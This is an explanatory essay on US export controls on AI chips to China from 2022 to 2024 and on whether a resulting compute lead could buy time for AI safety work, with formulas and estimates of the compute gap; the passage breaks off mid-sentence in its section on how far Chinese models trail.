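# AI chip export controls on China: the safety case, and the policy reversals of 2025

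## What did the United States restrict between 2022 and 2024?

Export controls are government rules that forbid companies to send listed goods to certain countries or buyers without a licence. Until the second half of 2022, American companies could freely sell their best artificial intelligence (AI) chips to most Chinese customers. On 7 October 2022, the United States imposed controls on exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024.

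The US government gave mainly military reasons for the controls. Some people who worried about catastrophes from AI itself supported them for a different reason. They thought that with far more computing power than their Chinese rivals, American developers might be able to slow down and work carefully without falling behind. The government loosened several restrictions during 2025. To judge how much safety ever mattered, one needs to know what the rules covered and what officials said they were for.

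### What AI chips do, and who makes them

AI models like those behind chatbots consist of billions of numbers called parameters. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text or other data through it in batches, adjusting the parameters after each batch to improve its predictions. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, over and over. An AI chip, usually a descendant of the graphics processors in gaming computers, does many thousands of these "multiply-accumulate" steps at once. Training a leading model still takes tens of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. The chips split the work and constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip.

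The speed of running a finished model also depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, can read roughly 2,000 gigabytes a second. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, so each read takes about a twenty-eighth of a second. A single user therefore gets at most about 28 tokens a second, however fast the chip can multiply. Operators ease this limit by serving many users with each read, but bandwidth is still a common bottleneck, especially for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. This is why AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies mounted right beside the processor.

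When the controls began, very few companies could make advanced AI chips or the memory and machines they required. Nvidia, in California, designed most of the world's AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactured Nvidia's best chips and most of the rival designs from AMD and Google. TSMC's most advanced production lines needed machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, sold. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produced nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). American firms also supplied many of the other tools in a chip factory and most of the design software. A government with leverage over these companies has leverage over the world's supply of AI computing power ("compute"), but nothing comparable over data or algorithms, which people can copy.

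### How an export control works

Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has a code and a technical description. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. An exporter must apply for a licence if its product matches the description and the control applies to the destination.

How strict a control is depends mostly on the licensing policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse applications unless there is a special reason to grant them, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its merits. The government can therefore tighten or loosen a control a great deal without changing the list.

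Two further instruments restrict exports according to the buyer or the intended use. Exporters need a licence to supply organisations on the Entity List, even with goods that others in the same country can buy freely. End-use controls require a licence when the exporter knows that the goods will be used for a certain purpose, such as building a supercomputer.

These controls would achieve little if they covered only exports from the United States, since most advanced chips are made in Taiwan and never enter the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore uses foreign direct product rules, which extend American law to a foreign-made item if the maker used specified American technology or software, or if the factory or a major piece of its equipment is itself a product of such technology. The first of the three rules, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022),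 justified this reach by saying that more conventional measures would not effectively limit the American contribution to Chinese supercomputing. Virtually every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so in practice the rules apply almost worldwide.

### October 2022: chips and the machines that make them

Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser announced the policy change behind it. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had long followed a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

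BIS set a fixed limit on the chips China could buy, at about the level of Nvidia's A100, rather than a sliding scale that would rise as American technology advanced. Under a fixed limit, the gap between the best American chips and those China may buy widens with every generation. Nvidia's next chip, the H100, scored more than three times as high as the A100 on the measure BIS used.

Sullivan also concluded from the sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine that export controls could harm adversaries as well as serve as a preventative tool. He spoke throughout about American technological leadership and military strength, and did not mention the danger that AI systems might escape their developers' control.

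The chip threshold in the 2022 rule required a licence for China only if a chip met two conditions. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and score at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic speed, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial.

The rule also restricted chipmaking, because China would not need to import chips if it could make its own. BIS put advanced manufacturing equipment on the control list. It also required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew that the item would help to make chips at an advanced Chinese factory. A factory counted as advanced if it made logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, dynamic memory at 18 nanometres or less, or flash memory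 with 128 layers or more. American citizens and residents needed a licence to support such factories even when the goods involved were wholly foreign. BIS applied its more lenient case-by-case review to licence applications for factories in China whose owners were headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries.

A separate control covered supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations a second) at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet. The rule also extended the licence requirement to more foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including the surveillance companies Dahua and Megvii and several national supercomputing centres.

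BIS put these restrictions into force within two weeks and took public comments only afterwards. It later defended the speed by arguing that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and acquire key equipment.

### October 2023: new thresholds and a wider map

The two-part test had an obvious loophole. In November 2022 Nvidia released the A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market with its link speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second but the same computing speed. The H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, followed in 2023. Both chips were legal to sell and very good for training AI models.

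The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), closed this gap. Officials had learned that some chips outside the 2022 threshold offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". BIS dropped link speed from the test and replaced the old arithmetic measure with a more exact one, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

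MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. The formula doubles this number because the industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip can typically do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the bit length gives much the same score whichever precision the maker advertises. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

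Nvidia rates the A100, for example, at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. On 8-bit numbers its rating is 624 trillion operations a second, and 624 × 8 also gives 4,992. (Nvidia also quotes figures twice as high for a shortcut that skips zeros in the data, but BIS excludes these.) The A800 computes at the same speed as the A100, so it has the same TPP. It needed a licence because the test no longer counted link speed.

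If the threshold had used TPP alone, buyers could have found another workaround by ordering more, smaller chips. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with non-planar transistors. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. If a designer split it into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,664 but the same density. Each would still need a licence, because the upper tier covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Four equal chips would have a TPP of 1,248 each and would not be covered, so the density rule makes evasion harder but does not rule it out.

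| Rule | Threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2022, chips | Link speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second and at least 4,800 on the earlier arithmetic measure |
| October 2023, upper tier | TPP of at least 4,800; or TPP of at least 1,600 with density of at least 5.92 |
| October 2023, lower tier | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with density from 1.6 up to 5.92; or TPP of at least 1,600 with density from 3.2 up to 5.92 |
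| December 2024, separate memory stacks | Bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre |

Exporters of data-centre chips in the lower tier could notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection instead of applying for a full licence. The same option covered the most powerful gaming chips, while weaker chips not meant for data centres were not controlled. Neither tier limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia soon designed another chip for China, the H20, which fell just below the new performance limits and had high memory bandwidth.

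BIS also used the 2023 rule to restrict sales outside China, citing credible reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres abroad. The rule extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries through which chips might travel, though it presumed approval for most of them. It also required a licence for sales to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore faced much the same barrier as its parent in Beijing.

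A Chinese developer could still rent time on restricted chips from a cloud provider, in a data centre outside China, without any chip changing hands. A member of the public had pointed this out in a comment on the 2022 rule. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering how to regulate such services.

On the same day BIS published a companion rule that brought in more types of manufacturing equipment.

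### December 2024: memory and more equipment

By late 2024 Washington saw China's own chip designers as a larger part of the problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) described a Chinese drive for an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry, with new factories, state money for research and funding for domestic toolmakers. A company such as Huawei could design a capable AI processor, but to make it useful for large models it also needed high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which came mainly from South Korea.

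BIS added HBM to the control list. The threshold is based on bandwidth density (the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of the stack), and BIS set it low enough to cover every type of HBM then in production. The control applies to memory sold separately. HBM already packaged with a processor falls under the rules for the processor, which is how large amounts of it could still enter China in chips like the H20.

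The rest of the package concerned manufacturing. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists new controls on 24 types of equipment and three types of software tool, and 140 additions to the Entity List. New foreign direct product rules covered equipment made abroad if it contained a chip that required American technology to produce, as almost any modern machine does. BIS exempted shipments from a group of allied countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose governments it expected to apply similar controls.

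A month later, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world.

### Safety, security and the official reasons

The debate over chip controls involves at least three dangers, which people often confuse by treating "AI safety" and "national security" as the same thing. The first is military use by a rival, in which China's armed forces use better AI to build better weapons or plan operations faster, and the AI works exactly as they intend. The second is misuse, in which people use AI to do serious harm, for instance in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. The third is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot correct. Safety advocates, meaning the researchers, companies, funders and campaigners who press for measures against catastrophic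 AI risks, care most about loss of control and large-scale misuse.

The official record is mostly about military use by a rival. In 2022 BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing for military decision-making, electronic warfare, designing nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and surveillance of its citizens. The preamble to that rule does not mention loss of control. The 2023 rule paid more attention to AI itself and singled out "frontier" models, the most capable at the time, but officials again worried about uses such as target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks.

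In 2024, BIS included misuse among its reasons for controlling HBM, writing that advanced AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Safety advocates commonly raise this concern. It differs from the military case because a non-expert with a weapon is a danger whichever country trained the model. BIS gave it part of one sentence, between military applications and offensive cyber operations.

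The 2023 rule came closest to a broader safety argument in its response to a comment from outside the government on the earlier controls. The commenter had written that unmonitored AI and supercomputers might fall into the wrong hands and threaten the world at large, and BIS replied only that it agreed.

Another commenter objected that Chinese weapons run mainly on older chips made in China. BIS conceded that some do, but replied that hypersonic missiles, and the supercomputers that help design advanced weapons, need the newest ones. That is a fair answer for those uses, but the controls were much broader and also restricted companies that wanted chips for chatbots and shopping recommendations. BIS justified this breadth by citing "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, which makes it hard for an exporter to know where a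 chip will end up. Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead explains the breadth more simply. When a commenter on the 2022 rule quoted his speech, BIS replied that the controls were consistent with the policy he had described.

These texts don't mention loss of control, but that is much weaker evidence of what individual officials had in mind than of what the government was prepared to defend in public. BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which refers to foreign military programmes, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and human rights. An official who worried about loss of control would have had little reason to say so in a preamble written to satisfy that law.

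The controls work differently on each of the three dangers. Denying chips to China directly affects what its armed forces can do with AI. It may also reduce misuse if some dangerous models would otherwise come from Chinese developers, but it does nothing to prevent misuse of American models. Loss of control is the hardest to reduce this way, because an American company can lose control of its own model however few chips China has.

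## How is a lead in computing power supposed to buy time for safety?

Safety advocates who worried about loss of control hoped that chip controls would help indirectly, by giving American developers a lead long enough to spend part of it on safety work. This time-buying argument has six premises:

1. The controls reduce the compute available to Chinese developers.
2. With less compute, Chinese developers take longer to match the best American models, which gives American developers a capability lead.
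3. A leader whose rivals are not close behind can afford to delay.
4. The leader will use the delay for safety work.
5. That work lowers the risk of a catastrophe.
6. The controls do not add more risk elsewhere than the safety work removes.

A person can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the six premises has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 26 percent (0.8⁶). This is a harsh way to score the argument, because most of the premises can be partly true. Controls that only halve a rival's compute, for example, may still gain some time.

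### Amodei's two-year example

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out the argument in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology. The host, Jordan Schneider, asked Amodei how he had come to favour export controls, pointing out that safety advocates, including Amodei, had warned about racing for years.

Amodei answered that if the two countries were level, each would find it rational to keep advancing the technology because of its economic and military value. He also agreed with opponents of American safety legislation that China will jump ahead if the United States slows itself down, calling their argument "absolutely correct". His solution was an American lead. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, "maybe we can spend six months of those two years" making sure that American systems are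 safe, and still be ahead.

A country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding back its rival. Amodei expected to need some of both, but acceleration leaves developers less time to be careful, while export controls widen the gap without reducing that time. He was less worried about competition among Western companies, because a single law can bind them all, and no comparable authority governs both the United States and China. He was tentative about the whole approach, which he said "may be futile".

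### From chips to months

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the controls could work without stopping every chip. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and trade on that scale is hard to hide. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a model that seemed to rival American ones at much lower cost, many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that they were never designed to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China.

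Researchers have found that models improve smoothly as developers use more compute to train them, a pattern known as scaling laws. In Amodei's illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Developers also keep finding methods that need less compute, so a rival with fewer chips can eventually reach any given level of capability, and the lead is the time this takes.

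Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, made a calculation that helps to convert compute into time. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing for himself. He used a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute has to wait until methods are ten times as efficient, which takes about 3.3 halvings. If the leader stopped completely, the rival would therefore catch up in a little over two years. The same sum gives a rough figure for the lead in an ordinary race:

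lead ≈ halving time × log₂(compute ratio)

With a halving time of 8 months and a ratio of 10, the lead is about 27 months. This estimate is very uncertain: Ho and colleagues put the halving time between 5 and 14 months, which gives a lead of 17 to 47 months. The formula also assumes that the rival knows all the leader's methods and that neither side adds chips. If both sides double their compute every year, the rival reaches the leader's old level sooner, and the lead falls to about 16 months.

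The lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months. Going from ten times China's compute to twenty times adds only eight months to a lead of 27. Faster research shortens the lead in calendar time. If AI systems did enough of the research to cut the halving time to four months, a tenfold advantage would give a lead of 13 months instead of 27, though each month would contain more progress.

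### How much delay a lead can pay for

Call the lead L, the delay d and the smallest margin the leader is willing to keep m, all in months. If the rival carries on at its usual pace, every month of delay costs a month of lead, so the leader can afford the delay only if:

L − d ≥ m

In Amodei's example, L is 24 months and d is 6, which leaves a margin of 18 months. The table shows the longest delay that would still preserve the margin, for three leads and three margins. The shortest lead, seven months, is the low end of Amodei's January 2025 estimate of how far DeepSeek's V3 model trailed American models.

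| Lead (months) | Longest delay if m = 6 | If m = 12 | If m = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 0 | None |
| 7 | 1 | None | None |

A leader with a 12-month lead can take Amodei's six months only if it accepts finishing six months ahead. With a seven-month lead, it would finish one month ahead. The leader doesn't have to stop completely, since working at half speed for a year also uses up six months of the lead. The safe margin depends on how bad the leader thinks losing would be and how well it can track its rival's progress. If it knows only that its lead is between 7 and 17 months, it would be prudent to plan for 7.

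The formula overstates how long the leader can delay, because copying is usually faster than discovering. Chinese developers can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If this lets a rival make one and a half months of progress for every month the leader delays, the condition becomes L − 1.5d ≥ m. With a six-month margin, a 24-month lead then allows 12 months of delay instead of 18, a 12-month lead allows four months, and a seven-month lead allows about 20 days.

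Theft can remove a large part of the lead at once. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Amodei said that the industry has "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and that people trying to steal them may be succeeding. If stolen methods were equal to five months of progress, the 24-month lead would allow less than nine months of delay and the 12-month lead about 20 days. The seven-month lead would already be below the margin. Thieves who took a finished model's parameters would have that model immediately, but would still need chips to run it widely and to train its successor.

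Much therefore depends on what the leader delays. If it stops training new models but keeps selling its best one, rivals can distil that model throughout the pause. If it trains a stronger model and holds it back for testing, rivals can't buy access, but the leader has to keep the model from being stolen and guard against the dangers it is testing for.

Treating "the United States" as the leader also overlooks competition among American companies. A company might be 12 months ahead of China but only two months ahead of its nearest American competitor. Acting alone, it could pause for at most two months before that competitor caught up. It could use the other ten months only if a law or an agreement made all the leading American developers wait together. Chip controls can give these companies a lead over China, but they don't make the companies coordinate a pause.

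### What six months would have to achieve

The delay is worthwhile only if the reduction in risk outweighs the delay's downsides. Carlsmith mainly wants to use the time for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably behave as their developers intend. Human researchers are scarce and slow, so he puts much of his hope in AI systems doing the research. If they can, six months of research might achieve far more than it would with human researchers alone, provided the AI systems have enough compute and people can trust their results.

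Delaying advanced AI has downsides even for someone who cares only about survival. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year, and safe advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths. Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1 percent chance per year of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would end both dangers, a year of delay has to lower the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point to be worth it. A six-month delay would have to lower it by half as much.

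Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy in the first few years. That seems right if the risk of losing control is 10 percent or more, because the delay would then need to remove at most a twentieth of it. For someone who puts the total risk at 0.3 percent, even perfect safety work might not justify a six-month delay on the stricter test. Much of the disagreement over whether to buy time is about how large the risk is to begin with.

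A leader could also use its compute advantage directly, by giving more of its chips to safety work while development continues. By the rough formula above, diverting half of its chips would halve the compute ratio and shorten its lead by one halving time, or about eight months. That is more than Amodei's six months, but it would give safety researchers a huge amount of compute.

### A model of the race

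*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a mathematical version of the claim that a larger lead makes the leader more careful. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random from zero up to some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

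A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

The case closest to the time-buying argument is the one in which every team knows every other team's capability. Call the gap between the leader and the runner-up Δ. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety level to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Its expected payoff from winning is then about s − Δ, its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Cutting corners therefore doesn't pay as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses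 the highest safety level that meets this condition:

s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

At an enmity of 1, a leader with a gap of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Doubling the gap to 0.4 lowers the chance to 60 percent, and so does halving the enmity while the gap stays at 0.2. In this model, the leader's safety level depends on the ratio of the gap to the enmity, so if export controls widened the gap by half and also raised enmity by half, the leader would be no more careful than before. The safety case for the controls therefore depends partly on whether they have damaged cooperation, which the model does not settle.

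The model's other results are less encouraging for anyone hoping to manage a race. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is two thirds. With five teams, it is five sixths. It falls to one half for two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Knowledge raises the risk because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. The numbers come from the assumed payoffs and are not forecasts, but the direction of each effect is informative.

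A lead is also of little use for safety if the leader does not believe it has one. *Information Hazards in AI Races* notes that an actor that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and take more risk than it would with accurate information.

Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications in their model, including that every team feels the same enmity towards every other and that teams settle on their final choices at once instead of reacting to each other over time. Three they don't list matter more for chip controls. First, capabilities are fixed, so no team can copy or steal from another. Second, only the gap between the top two teams matters, so if the runner-up is another American company, weakening a Chinese company in third place changes nothing. Third, a team can use a larger lead only to increase safety, while a real company could use it to pursue profit,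 market share or a still larger lead. Because the model assumes that the leader will use its advantage for safety, it can't be evidence that real companies do.

Later theorists had not settled how a lead affects caution either. The 2022 draft of *International Races for Risky Technologies*, a study of races between states, said that nobody had adequately studied how an actor's relative position changes the risks it takes.

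### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, describes the stakes more concretely through two scenarios for how the competition might stand in two years. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and curbed smuggling and distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing. When American developers release much stronger models in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind because of distillation, rented chips in foreign data centres, weak enforcement of the controls on chipmaking equipment, and looser American rules on chip sales.

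Anthropic's safety argument is mostly about the dangers of a close race. It wrote that companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models faster, "without taking prudent pre-deployment safety measures", and that governments might avoid regulating for fear of falling behind. Amodei had expressed the same worry in 2025. Anthropic wrote that a 12-to-24-month lead would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules and norms for AI, but it did not say that it or anyone else would use part of that lead to slow down. It recommended closing the loopholes in the controls, stopping distillation and promoting exports of American AI.

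The paper thus supports the idea that a close race discourages caution, which is weaker than the claim that a comfortable lead produces it. Only a lead at the top of Anthropic's range would allow Amodei's original bargain, in which six months go to safety work and 18 months of the lead remain. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in the controls.

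Anthropic also argued in the paper that a compute advantage compounds, because developers need compute to run the experiments that produce better methods, and AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If that is true, a rival with fewer chips also discovers less, and the lead will be longer than the simple formula suggests. But a leader who pauses then gives up the compounding as well as the months, and so loses more than it would if the advantage didn't compound.

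Amodei also made a more modest claim in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he listed chip controls among the measures that "preserve optionality", meaning that they keep choices open for later. On this view, the controls only have to make a delay possible if the evidence of danger becomes strong enough. He also proposed compulsory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block dangerous ones. Such a law could make all American developers wait at once, which a single company with a two-month lead over its nearest competitor cannot do.

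### Four other reasons for the same controls

Safety advocates have at least four other reasons to support chip controls, and none of them requires an American developer to slow down.

The simplest safety reason for wanting a lead is to keep less careful developers away from the frontier. Carlsmith imagines a race in which the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if one country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival can't win, the risk falls from 60 to 50 percent even if the winner never pauses. Buying time is meant to lower the remaining 50 percent. To argue that Chinese developers are less careful, Anthropic pointed out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cited a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent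 of overtly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is reasonable evidence about misuse safeguards, but much weaker evidence about who would be better at keeping control of a superintelligent system.

Preventing misuse is a separate aim. Chinese companies often release their models' parameters publicly, and users can then remove any safeguards. A lead delays when dangerous abilities become available in this form. Anthropic gave the example of its Mythos Preview model, which finds and exploits software flaws. With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. The lead gives defenders time to do this work whether or not the leader stops development. A developer that cared only about giving defenders the longest warning might even want to move faster.

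Some supporters want to use the lead as leverage for an agreement with China. Anthropic wrote that talks with China on safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage. In Carlsmith's example, a deal in which neither side rushed would cut the risk from 50 to 10 percent, a far larger reduction than winning the race could achieve. But leverage works only if the United States is willing to give something up. If it offers access to chips, it would eventually have to sell them, and that would shrink the lead on which every other argument depends.

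The last reason, and the one Amodei stresses most in his essays on export controls, is to keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that the goal was to prevent China and other authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance. In 2026 he compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A critic replied in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* that autocracy is an internal characteristic of a country, and that the better question is whether the country is aggressive towards others.

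People can accept some of these reasons and reject others. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 response to an essay by Amodei, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the United States should not sell advanced chips to China. But he thought an aggressively adversarial framing would lead to bad outcomes, and he criticised Anthropic for its commitment to racing.

A defence official who regards loss of control as science fiction and a safety researcher who thinks it quite likely might both want to stop chip sales to China. The official wants to preserve American military superiority, while the researcher wants to make a delay possible. If the controls work and American developers are 12 months ahead, the researcher would like to use six of those months for safety work, but the official would see no reason to give up even one. If China then offered a verifiable agreement to limit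 dangerous AI development in return for chips, the researcher might well accept it, and the official would probably refuse.

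## Did the controls give the United States a lead, and how large is it?

The defence official's and the safety researcher's arguments both depend on Chinese developers having less compute because of the controls, and releasing their models later as a result. The evidence for the compute shortage is strong, and American companies probably have about ten times as much compute as Chinese ones. But the best Chinese models have mostly trailed the best American ones by only four to eight months, which is less than a tenfold advantage would suggest, and the controls explain only part of that lag.

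### The compute gap

In its 2028 paper, Anthropic projected that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also projected that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

The Huawei figures come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis by Chris McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire multiplied the performance of each chip on the two companies' published roadmaps by an estimate of how many they would make. The 4 and 2 percent figures use deliberately generous assumptions that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. If Huawei makes half as many, McGuire's central case, its share is under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027.

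Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reached a similar result in 2026 by estimating how many chips Huawei could equip with memory. It estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so Epoch AI converted both totals into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which gave 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, a ratio of about 26. Huawei's share is at most 6 percent, even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

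Memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's output. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

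The research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about Huawei's supply of processors. It estimates that SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of processor dies a year for Huawei if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But according to McGuire, the same firm thought Huawei might make 1.5 million dies in 2025 and finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a memory shortage. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 chips for that year, so even past production is quite uncertain.

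Comparing Huawei with Nvidia is also a poor way to measure how much compute each country's developers can use, because Nvidia sells worldwide, Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Chinese developers use many Nvidia chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales of advanced chips.

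Astral Codex Ten, a blog, also puts the ratio of total compute at about 10. Anthropic credits its figure of 11 to "one study". The gap in spending is similar. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and that Goldman Sachs expected this to rise to nine times by 2027. Ten is therefore a reasonable working figure, though it rests mostly on projections from 2025 and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

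### Turning the ratio into months

The earlier formula for the lead counted only improvements in methods. Developers also train on more chips every year, and the two kinds of growth multiply. If a leading model's effective training compute (chips and better methods together) grows g-fold a year, a compute ratio of R is worth:

lead in years = log R / log g

If g is 10, for example, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is one year behind.

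According to McGuire, the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. If the compute needed for a given result also halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, better methods multiply that growth by another 2.8 a year, so g is about 12. The table shows the lead at both rates, and at a rate of 30 to illustrate what might happen if AI systems greatly accelerate research.

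| Compute ratio | Lead at g = 4.2 (chips only) | Lead at g = 12 (chips and methods) | Lead at g = 30 (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 19 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 31 | 29 months | 17 months | 12 months |

The middle column is the best guide to recent years, but progress may now be faster than the rate used there, which would shorten the lead. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning gained 6.

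Like the earlier formula, this one assumes that both sides know the same methods, and it leaves out copying. It also assumes that both sides put the same share of their chips into their largest training run. A Chinese company could concentrate its scarce chips on one model by serving fewer customers and running fewer experiments. The formula also leaves out what happens after training. A country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model for customers, research or its armed forces.

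### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with an average of seven. In 2026 it also compared closed models with those whose parameters anyone can download, a group in which Chinese developers are strong. The downloadable models were four months behind on average.

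The US government's estimate is slightly larger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), which belongs to the Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. It used a method from the design of school examinations, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

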